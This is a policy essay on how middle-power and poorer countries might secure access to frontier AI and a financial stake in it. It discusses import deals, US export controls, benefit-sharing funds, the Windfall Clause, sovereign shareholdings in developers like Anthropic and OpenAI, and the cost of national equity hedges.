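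### Leicht's case for importing AI

Leicht proposes that most middle powers import frontier AI from the United States, on terms their governments negotiate, instead of building a frontier developer. Countries now rely mostly on foreign open-weight models, consumer subscriptions and ordinary business contracts. Leicht considers all three unreliable, because open models usually lag behind the best ones and AI companies often change their prices and products.

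Leicht calls his alternative "compute for access". A government makes a long-term agreement with a developer, based on building data centres. The agreement secures particular AI services for the government and sets guarantees for the country's businesses when they sign their own contracts, so a small manufacturer would not have to bargain with OpenAI on its own. Leicht thinks a technology agreement between Britain and the United States came closest to this model, but it has stalled. OpenAI already makes deals with individual countries, though most of these deals are too small to supply a whole economy.

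Leicht wants these agreements to guard against three dangers. The mildest is that a developer gradually raises its prices or offers a worse product. Competition is the remedy, so a country should make sure its data centres can run models from several developers. It should also own the software that connects those models to its public services, so that it can switch developers more easily.

A more serious danger is that the supplier has too little compute and serves other customers first. Countries can't stockpile AI use as they can oil, because a model needs working chips each time it answers a question. Leicht suggests buying from data centres in several places, such as the Gulf and Norway, and building some at home. The Commerce Department described the UAE's new access to chips as coming "without compromising U.S. digital infrastructure buildout", which suggests that US needs would come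 first in a shortage.

The worst danger is a complete loss of access. Leicht thinks a cut-off would do lasting damage to the reputation of the country that ordered it, and to its AI companies. He also thinks no country can protect itself fully, because an economy that ran only on its own models and chips would be too inefficient in normal times. He suggests secure data centres for military and other sensitive work, with contracts that let the government run good models there. European countries could also keep a company such as Mistral as a shared fallback. The US government has already cut off foreign users once, in June 2026, so other governments have good reason to pay for this protection.

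However, Leicht warns against expecting too much from a national developer. A government that has spent several hundred million dollars on one may keep waiting for it to succeed while better options disappear. It may also push its own businesses and officials to use a worse product. His example is French civil servants who have to try a poor substitute for Zoom before giving up and making a phone call. He would support such developers only if this didn't get in the way of imports.

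The main weakness of trading compute for access is that a company can't guarantee its government will allow that access. The US government would therefore need to join the agreement, and even then a later administration might break it.

Leicht argues that middle powers should make the United States need them, by using the chokepoints they control and negotiating together. This only works if they keep control of the companies concerned. If an American firm bought a Japanese maker of chip materials, the factory might stay in Japan, but Washington would have more influence over the owner. Chatham House recommends that governments review foreign purchases of important AI-related firms and have the power to block them. They could then offer what those firms make in exchange for long-term access to models or compute. But if governments block sales, founders and investors may prefer to start companies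 where they can sell to the highest bidder.

### Aligning with one great power

Chatham House describes a stronger commitment, which it calls alignment. A country commits fully to either American or Chinese AI instead of working with both or joining other middle powers in a bloc. In return, it expects guaranteed access, better treatment, security and lower costs. Chatham House considers this the most coherent choice for many countries, especially those that face serious military threats or have few engineers.

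Aligning with the United States or China is quick, and it spares a country the cost of developing AI or making rival systems work together. But the country has few options if its partner's priorities change. It may have to accept foreign standards that its people dislike, and it loses access to the other side's technology and markets.

Chatham House uses the UAE as its example of alignment from a position of strength, and calls it "a valued partner, not a vassal state". The UAE did get unusually good terms. A broader American rule in November 2026 required licences for advanced chips going to Singapore, Malaysia, Indonesia, Thailand and Brazil, except for some shipments to American-owned users. Singapore is also rich and friendly with the United States, but its companies lacked the exemption that approved Emirati users had. This suggests that a direct bargain can secure terms that good relations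 alone do not. However, G42's exemption lasts less than nine months unless the United States extends or replaces it.

Chatham House advises countries to choose "informed dependence". It says they should keep enough experts to assess foreign systems, preserve a way out, and get written terms, including on when either side may suspend the arrangement. They should also use their land, energy or markets to win concessions when they make the deal, because once a country has moved its hospitals and ministries onto American systems, it has less to offer and would be harmed more by losing access.

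### What the United States could still withhold

A country that invests in a data centre on its own soil controls the building and its electricity, but not necessarily the AI that runs there. If OpenAI runs a model on servers in Abu Dhabi, the US government can order OpenAI to stop, just as it could if the servers were in Texas.

| What the US government could do | Effect on the country | How soon |
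|---|---|---|
| Order a developer to stop serving it | It loses that developer's models, even if they run on local servers | Almost immediately |
| Order American cloud companies to stop renting it computing | It loses the use of their chips unless it seizes them | Within days |
| Ban chip repairs and software support | Its own chips keep working, but fewer of them each year | Over months or years |
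| Stop sales of new chips | Its computing gradually falls behind | Over months or years |

A country is therefore safest with chips that its own government or companies own and operate, running models whose weights they already have. The UAE could probably keep running open-weight models on G42's chips for quite a long time. It would gain less by seizing a data centre full of Microsoft's chips, because any private models on them would probably be encrypted and the United States would almost certainly stop selling it chips.

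American control also continues after delivery. The November 2026 rule requires a licence when a supplier knows that a data centre will provide more than a set amount of computing to companies based in China or certain other countries. Morrison Foerster's legal guide, *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access and Advanced IC Design* (2026), gives this limit in a technical unit, and it is equivalent to roughly 760 of Nvidia's older H100 chips. The rule also applies if a data centre later starts serving such customers and transfers the chips for that purpose.

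Data centres already serving these customers must get a licence within 90 days or they may face restrictions on future chips. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) presents the rule as a way to stop Chinese companies from using restricted chips through data centres in other countries. That is a reasonable aim for the United States, but a country that has paid for its chips and housed them at home still can't freely choose its customers.

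The legal permission is fragile too. The Commerce Department changed the UAE's status in July without first asking for public comments, as American law allows for export controls, and could presumably change it back just as quickly.

### What the investor could withhold in return

The investor's most obvious source of leverage is electricity. The UAE could shut down data centres that serve American companies, but this would not hurt those companies much yet. The first 200 megawatts could power about 100,000 to 120,000 chips. At Leicht's prices, the chips and their data centres would cost $9 billion to $12 billion, or about 1.5 percent of what Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft together expect to invest in 2026. If the UAE fills all 5 gigawatts, the chips and data centres will cost $230 billion to $300 billion. American companies will then have much more to lose from a shutdown, but the UAE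 will probably have more to lose as well.

A country can also protect itself by investing gradually, so that it can stop if the United States breaks the agreement. Suppose it agrees to invest $100 billion in American data centres, spread evenly over ten years, in return for permission to buy 100,000 chips a year. If the United States stops the chip sales after three years, the country has invested $30 billion, has 300,000 chips and can withhold the other $70 billion. If it had invested everything at the start, it would have nothing left to withhold, and all $100 billion would already be in the United States. The UAE's promise to match its own data centres with American ones could protect it in this way if the two sides build at the same pace.

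The strength of the threat depends on how much American companies need the money. Spread evenly over ten years, the UAE's $1.4 trillion comes to $140 billion a year, or about a fifth of the four companies' expected investment in 2026, and only some of it is for AI. American companies could probably replace the money in a good year, but might struggle to do so when lenders were nervous.

The Gulf states can also offer military bases and their agreement to avoid Chinese AI. *Statement by Ambassador Yousef Al Otaiba on U.S. Commerce Department Authorization* (2025) presented the first chip licences as a sign of trust in both technology and national security. The UAE could threaten to work with Chinese companies again, and American officials would take that seriously. But if it carried out the threat, it would risk losing its American chips and models while it rebuilt those ties.

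Experts at a June 2026 workshop considered this kind of mutual leverage more useful than American promises, because other countries often don't see the United States as a reliable long-term partner. *AI Sovereignty, Diffusion, and Risk*, by Stanford's Program on Geopolitics, Technology, and Governance, summarises the discussion and warns that a country may be able to use its leverage only once. If the UAE cut off the electricity, for example, American companies would look for sites elsewhere, even if it restored power a week later. The summary suggests that a bargain for guaranteed access is most likely to work for countries with something the United States wants, such as India's data or Brazil's energy, but does not say what other countries could offer.

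## Stakes for countries that cannot afford to buy them

Most countries don't have billions to spare for shares, and few have a chokepoint or large amounts of cheap electricity to trade. They have to receive any stake in frontier AI as a gift or in exchange for something other than money.

The moral case for giving countries a stake in frontier AI doesn't depend on whether they can pay for it. Gabriel and Kasirzadeh (2026) argue in *The Case for Globally Beneficial Technology* that everyone has a claim to benefit materially from advanced technology, including people who did nothing to develop it. They contrast a family of London surgeons, who kept obstetric forceps secret for more than three generations to protect their business, with Volvo, which let other carmakers use its three-point seat belt without paying royalties.

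Gabriel and Kasirzadeh combine five arguments because they think no single one is decisive. The argument from human rights, for example, loses its force once people's basic needs are met. They defend a claim to benefit from AI, which is separate from a right to help govern it, so money or cheap services could satisfy the claim without any voting rights. They leave open how to deliver the benefits.

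In 2025 the Centre for the Governance of AI, a research organisation, published *Options and Motivations for International AI Benefit Sharing* (Dennis, Manning and colleagues). The paper groups the possible ways of sharing AI's benefits internationally by what a country receives: resources for developing AI, access to finished AI systems, or money.

### Three motives for sharing

People favour benefit sharing for three different reasons. Some want economic growth in poor countries, where most of the nearly 700 million people in extreme poverty live, and worry that AI will replace the low-wage work that many of these countries now sell abroad. Others want technological self-determination, a country's ability to develop, adopt and regulate technology as it chooses. The third reason is geopolitical, since a leading state may share AI to win allies, sell its companies' products or persuade other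 countries to accept safety rules.

| Motive | Design that suits it | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|
| Growth | Cash, dividends or cheap AI services | The country still relies on foreign developers |
| Self-determination | Compute, training and model weights held in the country | Expensive, and riskier if the AI is dangerous |
| Geopolitics | Use of the giver's own models, on conditions | The country becomes more dependent on the giver |

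The last two motives conflict most directly over whether the giver can take the benefit back. A government that shares AI to gain influence will prefer a benefit it can withdraw, because the threat of withdrawal keeps the recipient cooperative, but a country that wants self-determination needs one it can keep. Dennis and colleagues acknowledge that one side can see this dependence as a danger while the other sees it as an advantage.

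### Sharing resources

Developing AI takes compute, skilled people, data and knowledge of how to train models. Governments could build a shared pool of compute, as CERN's members did for physics equipment, and reserve time for developers in poorer countries. They could also subsidise chips or rented compute. Renting costs less at first and is easier to adjust, but the provider can more easily withdraw access.

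One resource is of little use without the others. A data centre in a country with few AI engineers may stand idle, and the engineers a country trains may leave. Dennis and colleagues cite a finding that only a fifth of the AI researchers trained in India stayed there in 2022. Training programmes therefore need to come with jobs. Microsoft and G42 planned something similar in Kenya, where a $1 billion investment was to include a laboratory in Nairobi for local AI businesses.

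Countries could also earn money from data. Under one proposal, a public trust would license data to AI developers and receive a percentage of the revenue from the models they trained on it. Countries would gain a small financial stake without buying shares, provided developers couldn't get equally good data free elsewhere.

Shared resources could help a country adapt models to its own languages and needs, but they are very unlikely to produce a frontier developer, because even a coalition of rich countries would struggle to pay for one. Shared resources can also help people who want to misuse AI. Dennis and colleagues suggest checking what users do with shared compute or building controls into the chips, but either measure would give outsiders power over resources meant to make the country more independent.

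### Sharing access

Letting people use an existing model is much cheaper than helping them build one. Many people can already use one, because the leading chatbots are available in most countries and some models are free to download. Dennis and colleagues accept that benefit sharing may be unnecessary if the market keeps spreading AI this quickly.

Price still limits heavier use. In January 2025 a ChatGPT Plus subscription cost $20 a month everywhere, or $240 a year, which was at least a fifth of the average income in low-income countries. Developers could charge less in poor countries, as Netflix does. But customers in rich countries might disguise their location to get the lower price, and developers that are losing money may not want to cut prices further.

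Governments could pay the difference, much as donors subsidise vaccines through Gavi, an international alliance. Rich countries might do this partly to promote their own companies. Between January 2020 and September 2023, the Export-Import Bank of the United States, which lends to foreign buyers of American goods, authorised nearly $8 million to help countries buy American AI. That is a tiny sum, but this kind of financing could easily grow.

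A cheap subscription would do nothing directly for most people in sub-Saharan Africa, where only 37 percent were online in 2023. Dennis and colleagues recommend starting with internet connections and with AI for particular tasks in health, farming and education. These are useful however frontier AI develops and carry less risk than general-purpose models.

Open models would give these countries some protection against being cut off. But Brookings warns that OpenAI and Mistral have retreated from openness, and that governments may discourage it further as AI becomes more important to national security.

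### Sharing the money

Cash is the most flexible benefit, since a government can spend it on AI, roads or school meals. The simplest way to provide it would be for the United States to tax AI profits and increase foreign aid. But only five of 31 rich countries exceeded the United Nations' aid target of 0.7 percent of national income in 2023, which suggests that voters may not want to send much of any new wealth abroad.

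Dennis and colleagues describe two alternatives. The first is a global fund, paid for by AI developers and their host countries, that would give grants for development or for infrastructure such as power and internet connections. The second is an international version of the AI Growth Bond, which Casey, Roy and Rockall proposed for Britain in 2024. A public body or a group of governments would buy shares in companies along the AI supply chain, such as developers and chipmakers, and distribute the dividends internationally.

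The argument for holding shares is that they work as insurance. If AI takes over much paid work, wages may fall while AI companies become more valuable, so the fund would have the most to distribute when people most needed it. If AI disappoints, the fund will lose money, but fewer people will have lost their jobs. The insurance is imperfect because AI could put many people out of work while competition keeps the companies' profits low.

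Shares may also last longer than grants. RadicalxChange, a group that promotes new forms of shared ownership, argues that payments funded by AI profits continue only while politicians find them convenient, and that ownership is harder to take away.

Three questions decide what kind of stake recipients would really have:

- **Who pays for the shares?** Rich governments could pay from taxes, or companies could donate shares. Borrowing would work badly at first. If the fund borrowed $15 billion at 4 percent interest, it would owe $600 million a year, while a 2 percent dividend would bring in only $300 million.
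- **Who holds them?** The public body would own the shares, and recipient countries would have only a claim on its payments. They would therefore depend on its managers and rules as well as on the companies.
- **Who votes them?** Dennis and colleagues don't say. If the donors voted, the fund would add to the influence of countries that already have the most. Recipient governments could vote in proportion to their populations, but they would need to agree on how to divide or combine their votes. The fund could also appoint independent trustees or buy shares without votes.

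The companies would probably prefer the last option. The LPE Project, which publishes work on law and political economy, likewise thinks private negotiations over the American plans for public stakes in AI companies would produce non-voting shares, or a contractual right to revenue that a later government could cancel.

### How much each person would get

A fund that holds 1 percent of a company worth $1.5 trillion has shares worth $15 billion. If the company pays out 2 percent of its value in a year, the fund receives $300 million. Divided among one billion people, that is 30 cents each, before the cost of delivering it.

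Giving away the $15 billion at the start would give each person $15, as much as 50 years of these payments. The fund would do better only if the shares rose a lot or the dividends grew. Until the companies started paying dividends, the fund would have to sell shares or pay nothing.

| What the fund holds and pays | Value of shares | Paid out each year | Recipients | Each person gets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
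| 1% of a $1.5 trillion company, paying 2% | $15 billion | $300 million | 1 billion | $0.30 |
| 10% of the same company | $150 billion | $3 billion | 1 billion | $3 |
| 10% of an industry worth $15 trillion | $1.5 trillion | $30 billion | 1 billion | $30 |
| The same, paying 4% | $1.5 trillion | $60 billion | 1 billion | $60 |
| The same, for fewer people | $1.5 trillion | $60 billion | 700 million | $86 |

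The $86 in the last row is about a month's income for someone living on $3 a day, so it would matter a great deal. But at those prices the shares would cost $1.5 trillion, roughly twice what Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft together expect to invest in 2026.

A rising share price alone can't make the payments large. If the company in the first row became 100 times more valuable, it would be worth $150 trillion, more than the whole world produces in a year, and each person would still get only $30. For payments to be large, the fund must own a large part of the industry and get the shares cheaply, either by buying them early or by receiving them free.

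A government could require AI companies based in its country to hand over shares, but it would probably put its own citizens first. *The Public Should Own Half of the Big A.I. Companies*, from the Office of Senator Bernie Sanders, proposes an American fund that would use its stake to benefit Americans. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, has suggested giving the US government 5 percent of the company, according to Blueprint for Free Speech's *How public good can trump private profit*. Equal Right's *How an AI Commons Fund can deliver UBI for All* makes a broader proposal on the grounds that developers trained their models on humanity's accumulated writing, art and code. That reasoning applies equally to Kenyan, Indonesian and American writers, but Kenya and Indonesia can't force American companies to issue shares.

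### The Windfall Clause

An older proposal relied on companies to commit the money voluntarily. In 2020 the Future of Humanity Institute, then a research centre at Oxford University, proposed the Windfall Clause, a binding promise by an AI company to donate a meaningful part of its profits if they reached an unprecedented level. That level could be a noticeable fraction of the world's economic output.

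Suppose the threshold is 1 percent of world output, or about $1.2 trillion, and the company promises to donate a fifth of any profit above that. If it makes a $2 trillion profit in a year, it donates $160 billion, enough to give a billion people $160 each. It would donate nothing on a profit of $1 trillion, even though that would be very large by today's standards.

The idea was for companies to commit early to sharing any windfall profits, when such profits seemed unlikely and the promise cost little. A company that already expected a windfall would have much more reason to refuse, and its shareholders might argue that its directors had no right to give so much away.

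No leading AI company appears to have adopted the clause. OpenAI came closest with its original structure, which capped investors' returns and sent anything above the cap to a non-profit. In early 2025, Dennis and colleagues described OpenAI's plans to drop that model. No other company in the AI supply chain then had a structure that required it to distribute profits above a set level. The Future of Life Institute (2026), which campaigns on risks from AI, reports that OpenAI's non-profit decided to keep control because of outside pressure, although the business still planned to become a public benefit corporation.

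Other promises are limited to a fixed sum or to personal wealth. *OpenAI Foundation pledges $1 billion to mitigate some of the jobs* (Beaty, 2026) reports that OpenAI's non-profit pledged in March 2026 to give away $1 billion over the following year. *Anthropic Co-Founders Pledge to Donate 80% of Wealth as AI Risks Mount* (IBTimes UK) describes personal pledges, which don't commit Anthropic's profits.

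### Sharing in exchange for safety

A leading state might share the benefits of AI out of self-interest. Justen (2024), in *Sharing the AI Windfall*, argues that the United States could offer money, AI services or protection to countries that adopt safety rules and help keep dangerous AI from spreading. It could also pay rivals to stop racing, which would give American developers more time to test their systems.

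Suppose a country could spend $20 billion on a frontier project with a 10 percent chance of winning a prize worth $500 billion. On average the project is worth $50 billion minus its cost, or $30 billion. If the leading state credibly offers the country $40 billion to drop the project, it should accept.

If the leading state shares technology that could raise the country's chance of winning to 20 percent, the project becomes worth $80 billion and the country has more reason to race. Dennis and colleagues raise this danger, which is a good reason to share money or finished services instead of the means to build frontier AI.

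Justen distinguishes benefit sharing from power sharing, meaning arrangements that change how much power the two sides have over each other. Under benefit sharing, the United States might let other countries use a model one to three generations old, for example, while monitoring them and keeping the ability to cut them off. Power sharing could include giving them a vote on whether to release a new model. Justen thinks a country would probably want some power before giving up anything as important as its own frontier project.

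The poorest countries have no such project to give up, so this argument helps them least. They could still help stop chip smuggling or refuse to host developers trying to escape safety rules. That would be worth something to the United States, though probably much less than the cooperation of a country with advanced industry. In June 2026 Anthropic's Dario Amodei told G7 leaders that international cooperation should include controlled access to frontier models, according to PYMNTS's *Leading AI Execs Call for U.S.-led Coalition to Set AI Rules* (2026). The G7 countries are rich democracies and have much more to offer in return than the poorest countries do.

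MacAskill's plan for an international project is unusually generous because it reserves 10 percent of the shares for outside countries that follow its rules. If all other UN members qualified and the project distributed $100 billion, each country would get about $27 million plus 67 cents per inhabitant. The $27 million is about 2 cents per person in India but more than $2,000 per person in Tuvalu.

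Any such bargain also requires other countries to trust the leading state. Justen suggests independent inspections, small steps that either side can reverse, and having a third party hold valuable assets that a country would lose if it broke the deal. But AI might eventually make one state powerful enough to ignore such penalties. A poor country should therefore want as much as possible at the beginning, while the leading state still values its cooperation.

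### Whether sharing makes countries more dependent

*The Politics of AI Benefit-Sharing* (Wiaterek and Snoeij, 2025) argues that AI benefit sharing is likely to strengthen the United States and China rather than make other countries more independent. The paper gives few details, but its example of genetic resources and health shows how a benefit-sharing agreement can fail. Poorer countries have supplied material for research but have usually not received the resulting products, such as those used against pandemics.

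Under the Nagoya Protocol, a treaty on genetic resources, a company that wants a plant or microbe from another country negotiates a contract and promises to share what it earns. This arrangement depended on the company needing a physical sample. Researchers now publish genetic sequences in open databases, so a company can often develop a product from the data without collecting a sample or signing a contract. One Ocean Hub, a research programme on the oceans, calls this "something of a loophole".

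Belfield mentions the Nagoya Protocol as a possible precedent for sharing AI with poorer countries, because it promised them benefits in exchange for their resources. Its loophole makes it a worrying precedent. A country might trade its data for access to AI, and developers might then find that they can generate similar data themselves. Once the country has nothing left to withhold, developers have little reason to keep providing access.

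Benefit sharing can also be coercive from the start. Dennis and colleagues describe how a leading state could restrict technology that would otherwise have spread through ordinary trade, then offer to relax the restrictions in return for concessions. It could also provide cheap AI until a country's schools and tax offices relied on it, then threaten to cut off access.

One reply is that sharing has sometimes worked before. *Advancing safe and beneficial AI adoption in Global Majority countries* (Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, 2025) points out that patent pools and licence terms that varied by country helped more people get life-saving medicines. These arrangements reduced what countries had to pay without requiring each of them to have something valuable to trade.

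The failures under Nagoya also count against some designs more than others. Morgera (2017), in *Fair and Equitable Benefit Sharing*, contrasts Nagoya's separate contracts with a treaty on food crops, which handles listed crops such as rice and maize through a common system. A common fund can keep paying a country even after companies stop needing that country's material. An AI fund that owned shares would have the same advantage, but someone would have to give it the shares.

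The other reply is that countries will probably depend on foreign AI even if nobody shares anything, so the terms matter more than whether to accept help. The European Council on Foreign Relations' *Reducing global imbalances in AI* (2026) recommends jointly governed infrastructure, binding rights of access and clauses that keep services running in a crisis. These would be better than a subscription, but a poor country could do little if a powerful one broke the agreement. Money already received or model weights already downloaded would be safer.

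Wiaterek and Snoeij later helped write a proposal that tries to address their own criticism, *AI Benefit-Sharing Framework* (Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues, Oxford, December 2025). The framework defines benefit sharing as fair access to AI's opportunities and gains "under conditions of safety". It proposes redistributing economic gains, transferring technology and skills, and taking measures to stop dangerous capabilities from spreading. The last two aims conflict, since teaching more people to build powerful AI also makes the technology harder to control.

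Ten days later, the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative published suggestions for the AI summit that India was to host in February 2026. It proposed using India's public supercomputers to provide computing credits and host multilingual models for partner countries. It also called for shared licences and patents, a review of how AI was helping or harming people in poorer countries, and coalitions of countries with similar needs. These steps would mostly transfer technology and skills, and none would give poorer countries a share of AI companies' profits.

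## How much foreign states own now, and how much they would need

Several governments already own shares in frontier developers. Holdings whose size is public are usually around 1 percent of the company, but no figure is available for many others.

The largest stake of known size belongs to GIC, which manages Singapore's foreign reserves. GIC invested more than $4.5 billion in Anthropic over three funding rounds and owned about 1 percent of the company after its public offering in November 2026, according to Le Fil IA's *Comment Notable Capital, GIC et Baillie Gifford ont massivement misé sur Anthropic* (2026). At the offering price, the stake was worth about $15 billion, more than three times what GIC had paid. GIC plans to keep the stake, according to EconoTimes' *GIC Plans to Stay Invested in Anthropic After Nasdaq IPO* (2026).

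MGX, the Abu Dhabi firm that also invests in Stargate, owns parts of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI, but it doesn't appear to have published the percentages. In its latest OpenAI purchase, in March 2026, MGX was one of at least eight investors supplying about $10 billion of the company's new funding, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Set to Raise $10 Billion From MGX, Coatue, Thrive* (2026). The round valued OpenAI at $852 billion, so MGX's part of the $10 billion must have bought less than about 1.2 percent. *Leaked Cap Table* (2026), an anonymous web page, lists MGX's total stake in OpenAI as 0.69 percent, which is plausible but unconfirmed.

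Announcements list other state investors without the amount each one paid. Temasek, Singapore's other state investor, joined Anthropic's May 2026 round, according to Anthropic (2026), and OpenAI's March round, according to The Paypers. The Daily Star's *Anthropic raises $30 billion, now valued at $380 billion* names the Qatar Investment Authority among the investors in Anthropic's February round.

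Gulf investors have also bought stakes in Zhipu and MiniMax, two publicly traded Chinese developers, according to *中东土豪，扫货AI* (王, 2026), an article on the Chinese business site Huxiu.

| Investor | Developer | When it bought | Amount | Percentage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GIC (Singapore) | Anthropic | September 2025, February and May 2026 | Over $4.5 billion | About 1% |
| Temasek (Singapore) | Anthropic | May 2026 | Undisclosed | Undisclosed |
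| Temasek (Singapore) | OpenAI | March 2026 | Undisclosed | Undisclosed |
| MGX (Abu Dhabi) | OpenAI | 2024 and March 2026 | Undisclosed; under $10 billion in 2026 | 0.69%, unconfirmed |
| MGX (Abu Dhabi) | Anthropic | February and May 2026 | Undisclosed | Undisclosed |
| MGX (Abu Dhabi) | xAI, now part of SpaceX | January 2026 | Undisclosed | Undisclosed |
| Qatar Investment Authority | Anthropic | February 2026 | Undisclosed | Undisclosed |
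| Humain (Saudi Arabia) | xAI, now part of SpaceX | February 2026 | $3 billion | Undisclosed |
| Prosperity7 (Saudi Aramco's fund) | Zhipu | Mid-2024 | 213 million yuan, about $30 million | About 1.2% |
| Abu Dhabi Investment Authority | MiniMax | At its public offering | $65 million | Undisclosed |

Prosperity7 made the best return of any holder whose figures are public. In September 2026, its Zhipu shares were worth about 17 times what it paid for them. But that was only about $550 million, because the original investment was small.

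Even a known percentage can overstate what a country owns. Dina (2026) reports in *MGX AI fund hits $50bn as Abu Dhabi courts outsiders* that MGX raised nearly $50 billion for its AI fund, partly from other governments' funds and from pension funds around the world. Abu Dhabi will have to share the fund's profits with these investors.

Large companies own far more than any foreign state. After Anthropic's offering, Amazon held 14.6 percent of the company and Google held 13.4 percent, according to *Anthropic After the IPO* (Zinner, 2026). Amazon, Nvidia and the Japanese investor SoftBank agreed to supply $110 billion of the $122 billion in OpenAI's March funding round, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Valued at $852 Billion After Mega $122 Billion Round* (2026).

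### Norway's indirect stake

Norway owns part of the industry without having picked a developer, because its sovereign wealth fund follows a broad index of the world's listed shares. The fund invests the country's oil revenue, is worth around $2 trillion, and owns on average about 1.5 percent of every listed company. It is not allowed to buy most unlisted shares, so it could not join the private funding rounds that GIC and MGX joined. It owns shares in Google and Meta, which build frontier models, in Amazon and Microsoft, which own parts of other developers, and in Nvidia, which sells chips to nearly all of them.

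If the fund owns 1.2 percent of both Amazon and Google, it indirectly owns 1.2 percent of their combined 28 percent stake in Anthropic. That is about 0.34 percent of Anthropic, worth $5 billion at the offering price, which is a third of the value of GIC's stake.

Owning Amazon and Google shares gives Norway's fund a little exposure to Anthropic cheaply, but getting a lot this way would be expensive. To reach 1 percent of Anthropic, the fund would need about 3.6 percent of each company. The extra shares would cost $24 billion for every trillion dollars of the two companies' combined value, and most of that money would go toward stakes in warehouses, advertising and other businesses. Norway would also receive Anthropic's dividends only if Amazon and Google passed them on. But the fund does well if the profits from AI go to chipmakers or cloud companies, whereas GIC's Anthropic shares might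 not.

### What the 2026 listings changed

Until June 2026, a state that wanted to own part of OpenAI, Anthropic or xAI directly had to get into a private funding round or find an existing owner willing to sell. This favoured large, well-connected investors. Few countries could match Abu Dhabi. It had created MGX specifically for AI after ChatGPT appeared, and the firm was aiming for more than $100 billion in assets, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI, Anthropic Deals Power Abu Dhabi’s $100 Billion AI Bet* (2026).

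SpaceX listed first, raising $75 billion in June, or $86.25 billion after the banks running the sale bought extra shares. It had merged with xAI in February, as The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reports, so buying its shares means buying into a much older rocket and satellite business as well as a frontier developer.

Anthropic's listing in November gave investors a more direct way to invest in AI. The company sold its shares at $83 each, above the planned range of $70 to $78, and sold about 19 percent more of them than planned, according to The Business Times' *Anthropic valued at US$1.5 trillion as IPO raises record US$81 billion* (2026). It raised $81.3 billion, a record for a stock-market debut. Extra shares sold through the banks brought the total to $93.5 billion, which also exceeded SpaceX's final total. Seven technology companies, including Google, Nvidia and Microsoft, bought another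 $26 billion of shares privately at the same price.

Ordinary people abroad could also buy shares. Individuals in Europe could take part in the offering, according to *Anthropic IPO* (Dina, 2026). In Singapore, online brokers said Anthropic was the most-traded stock on its first day, according to *Anthropic’s listing draws massive interest from S’pore retail investors* (Lim, 2026). Investors sought six to seven times as many shares as were on offer, so many must have received fewer than they wanted or had to buy later at the market price.

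The main change for governments is that any fund with a broker can now build a stake gradually and sell it again. Index investors such as Norway's fund will tend to buy Anthropic shares once their index includes the company. OpenAI has sold more than $3 billion of shares to individuals through banks, but it is still private, so a smaller fund can't easily own a stake in every likely winner.

Shares that citizens buy for themselves don't protect the whole country. A Singaporean lawyer with savings may own Anthropic shares while a call-centre worker who loses a job to AI owns none. *Controlling the capital after AGI* (Trammell and Ho, 2026) gives several reasons why a state might invest on its people's behalf. People may save too little or invest badly, and a large fund can make investments that individuals can't. The fund also receives its dividends wherever a company operates or moves, while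 a government can tax only companies within its jurisdiction. That last advantage is probably the most important for a country with no frontier developer.

### The price of a national hedge

A single country, like a global fund, could use AI shares as a hedge, an investment that gains when its owner loses money elsewhere.

Suppose a country with a gross domestic product (GDP) of $500 billion expects to lose 5 percent of it, or $25 billion a year. If a developer worth $1.5 trillion today grows tenfold, to $15 trillion, and then pays out 3 percent of its value each year, its shareholders will receive $450 billion a year. To receive $25 billion of that, the country would need to own about 5.6 percent of the company. At today's price, that stake would cost $83 billion, or 17 percent of the country's GDP.

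The general formula is:

**cost today = yearly loss ÷ (growth × payout × part of the stake left after dilution)**

Dilution is the fall in an owner's percentage when a company issues new shares to others. With no dilution, the last term is 1 and the cost is $25 billion ÷ (10 × 0.03), or $83 billion. The company's present value isn't in the formula, so a country could buy 5.6 percent of one company or 2.8 percent of each of two equally valuable ones and would pay the same, as long as both grew tenfold.

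The result changes a great deal with the assumptions:

| Growth | Yearly payout | Dilution | Stake needed today | Cost (US$ billion) | Part of GDP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 times | 3% | None | 5.6% | 83 | 17% |
| 20 times | 3% | None | 2.8% | 42 | 8% |
| 5 times | 3% | None | 11.1% | 167 | 33% |
| 10 times | 5% | None | 3.3% | 50 | 10% |
| 10 times | 1% | None | 16.7% | 250 | 50% |
| 10 times | 3% | 40% | 9.3% | 139 | 28% |
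| 20 times | 5% | None | 1.7% | 25 | 5% |
| 5 times | 1% | 40% | 55.6% | 833 | 167% |

The last case is absurd because the country would have to buy more than half the company and spend well over a year's GDP. But none of its three assumptions is extreme by itself. Taxes on foreign shareholders would raise every figure in the table.

Anthropic's early investors seem to have experienced nearly 40 percent dilution. The company's valuation rose 24-fold between March 2025 and its public offering, from $61.5 billion to $1.5 trillion, but the venture firm Notable Capital, which invested at the lower price, had made only about 15 times its money on paper, according to Le Fil IA. If new shares explain the difference, the firm's percentage of Anthropic shrank by almost two fifths in twenty months. Future dilution may be slower now that the company is so large, though it still has a lot of computing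 to pay for. The November offering and private sale alone diluted existing owners by about 8 percent.

The payout rate matters less than the table suggests, because a country can also sell shares. If the company paid out nothing and reinvested its profits well, the country could sell 3 percent of its holding each year and raise the same $25 billion at first. The remaining shares should rise in value by roughly enough to make up for those it sold. But the country would have to find buyers at a good price every year, even in bad years.

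Tenfold growth is the boldest assumption. The $450 billion payout would be nearly ten times Anthropic's annualized revenue in May 2026, which was $47 billion. If the growth took ten years, the company's value would have to rise by 26 percent a year. The country might need the money much sooner. If it had borrowed the $83 billion at 4 percent, it would owe $3.3 billion in interest every year while it waited.

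### Who could afford it

Norway and Vietnam both have economies of roughly $500 billion. Norway could pay for the hedge by moving about 4 percent of its fund from other investments. Vietnam has about eighteen times as many people and no comparable fund, so it would have to borrow the money or take it from public services. The hedge is therefore easiest to fund for countries with large savings, which could also better withstand the loss without it.

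The amount is also large relative to the market. It would have bought almost 90 percent of the shares that Anthropic sold in its public offering. The world's sovereign wealth funds together put only about $66 billion into AI and digital infrastructure in 2025, according to figures 王 cites from the research firm Global SWF. A country buying this much would probably push up the price before it had finished.

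A few small countries can hedge by owning stakes in frontier AI companies, but only because most others don't. The countries outside the United States and China could not all do so. Together they produce about $70 trillion a year, so a 5 percent loss would cost them $3.5 trillion. To cover that, they would need to own nearly eight companies outright, each worth $15 trillion and paying out $450 billion a year.

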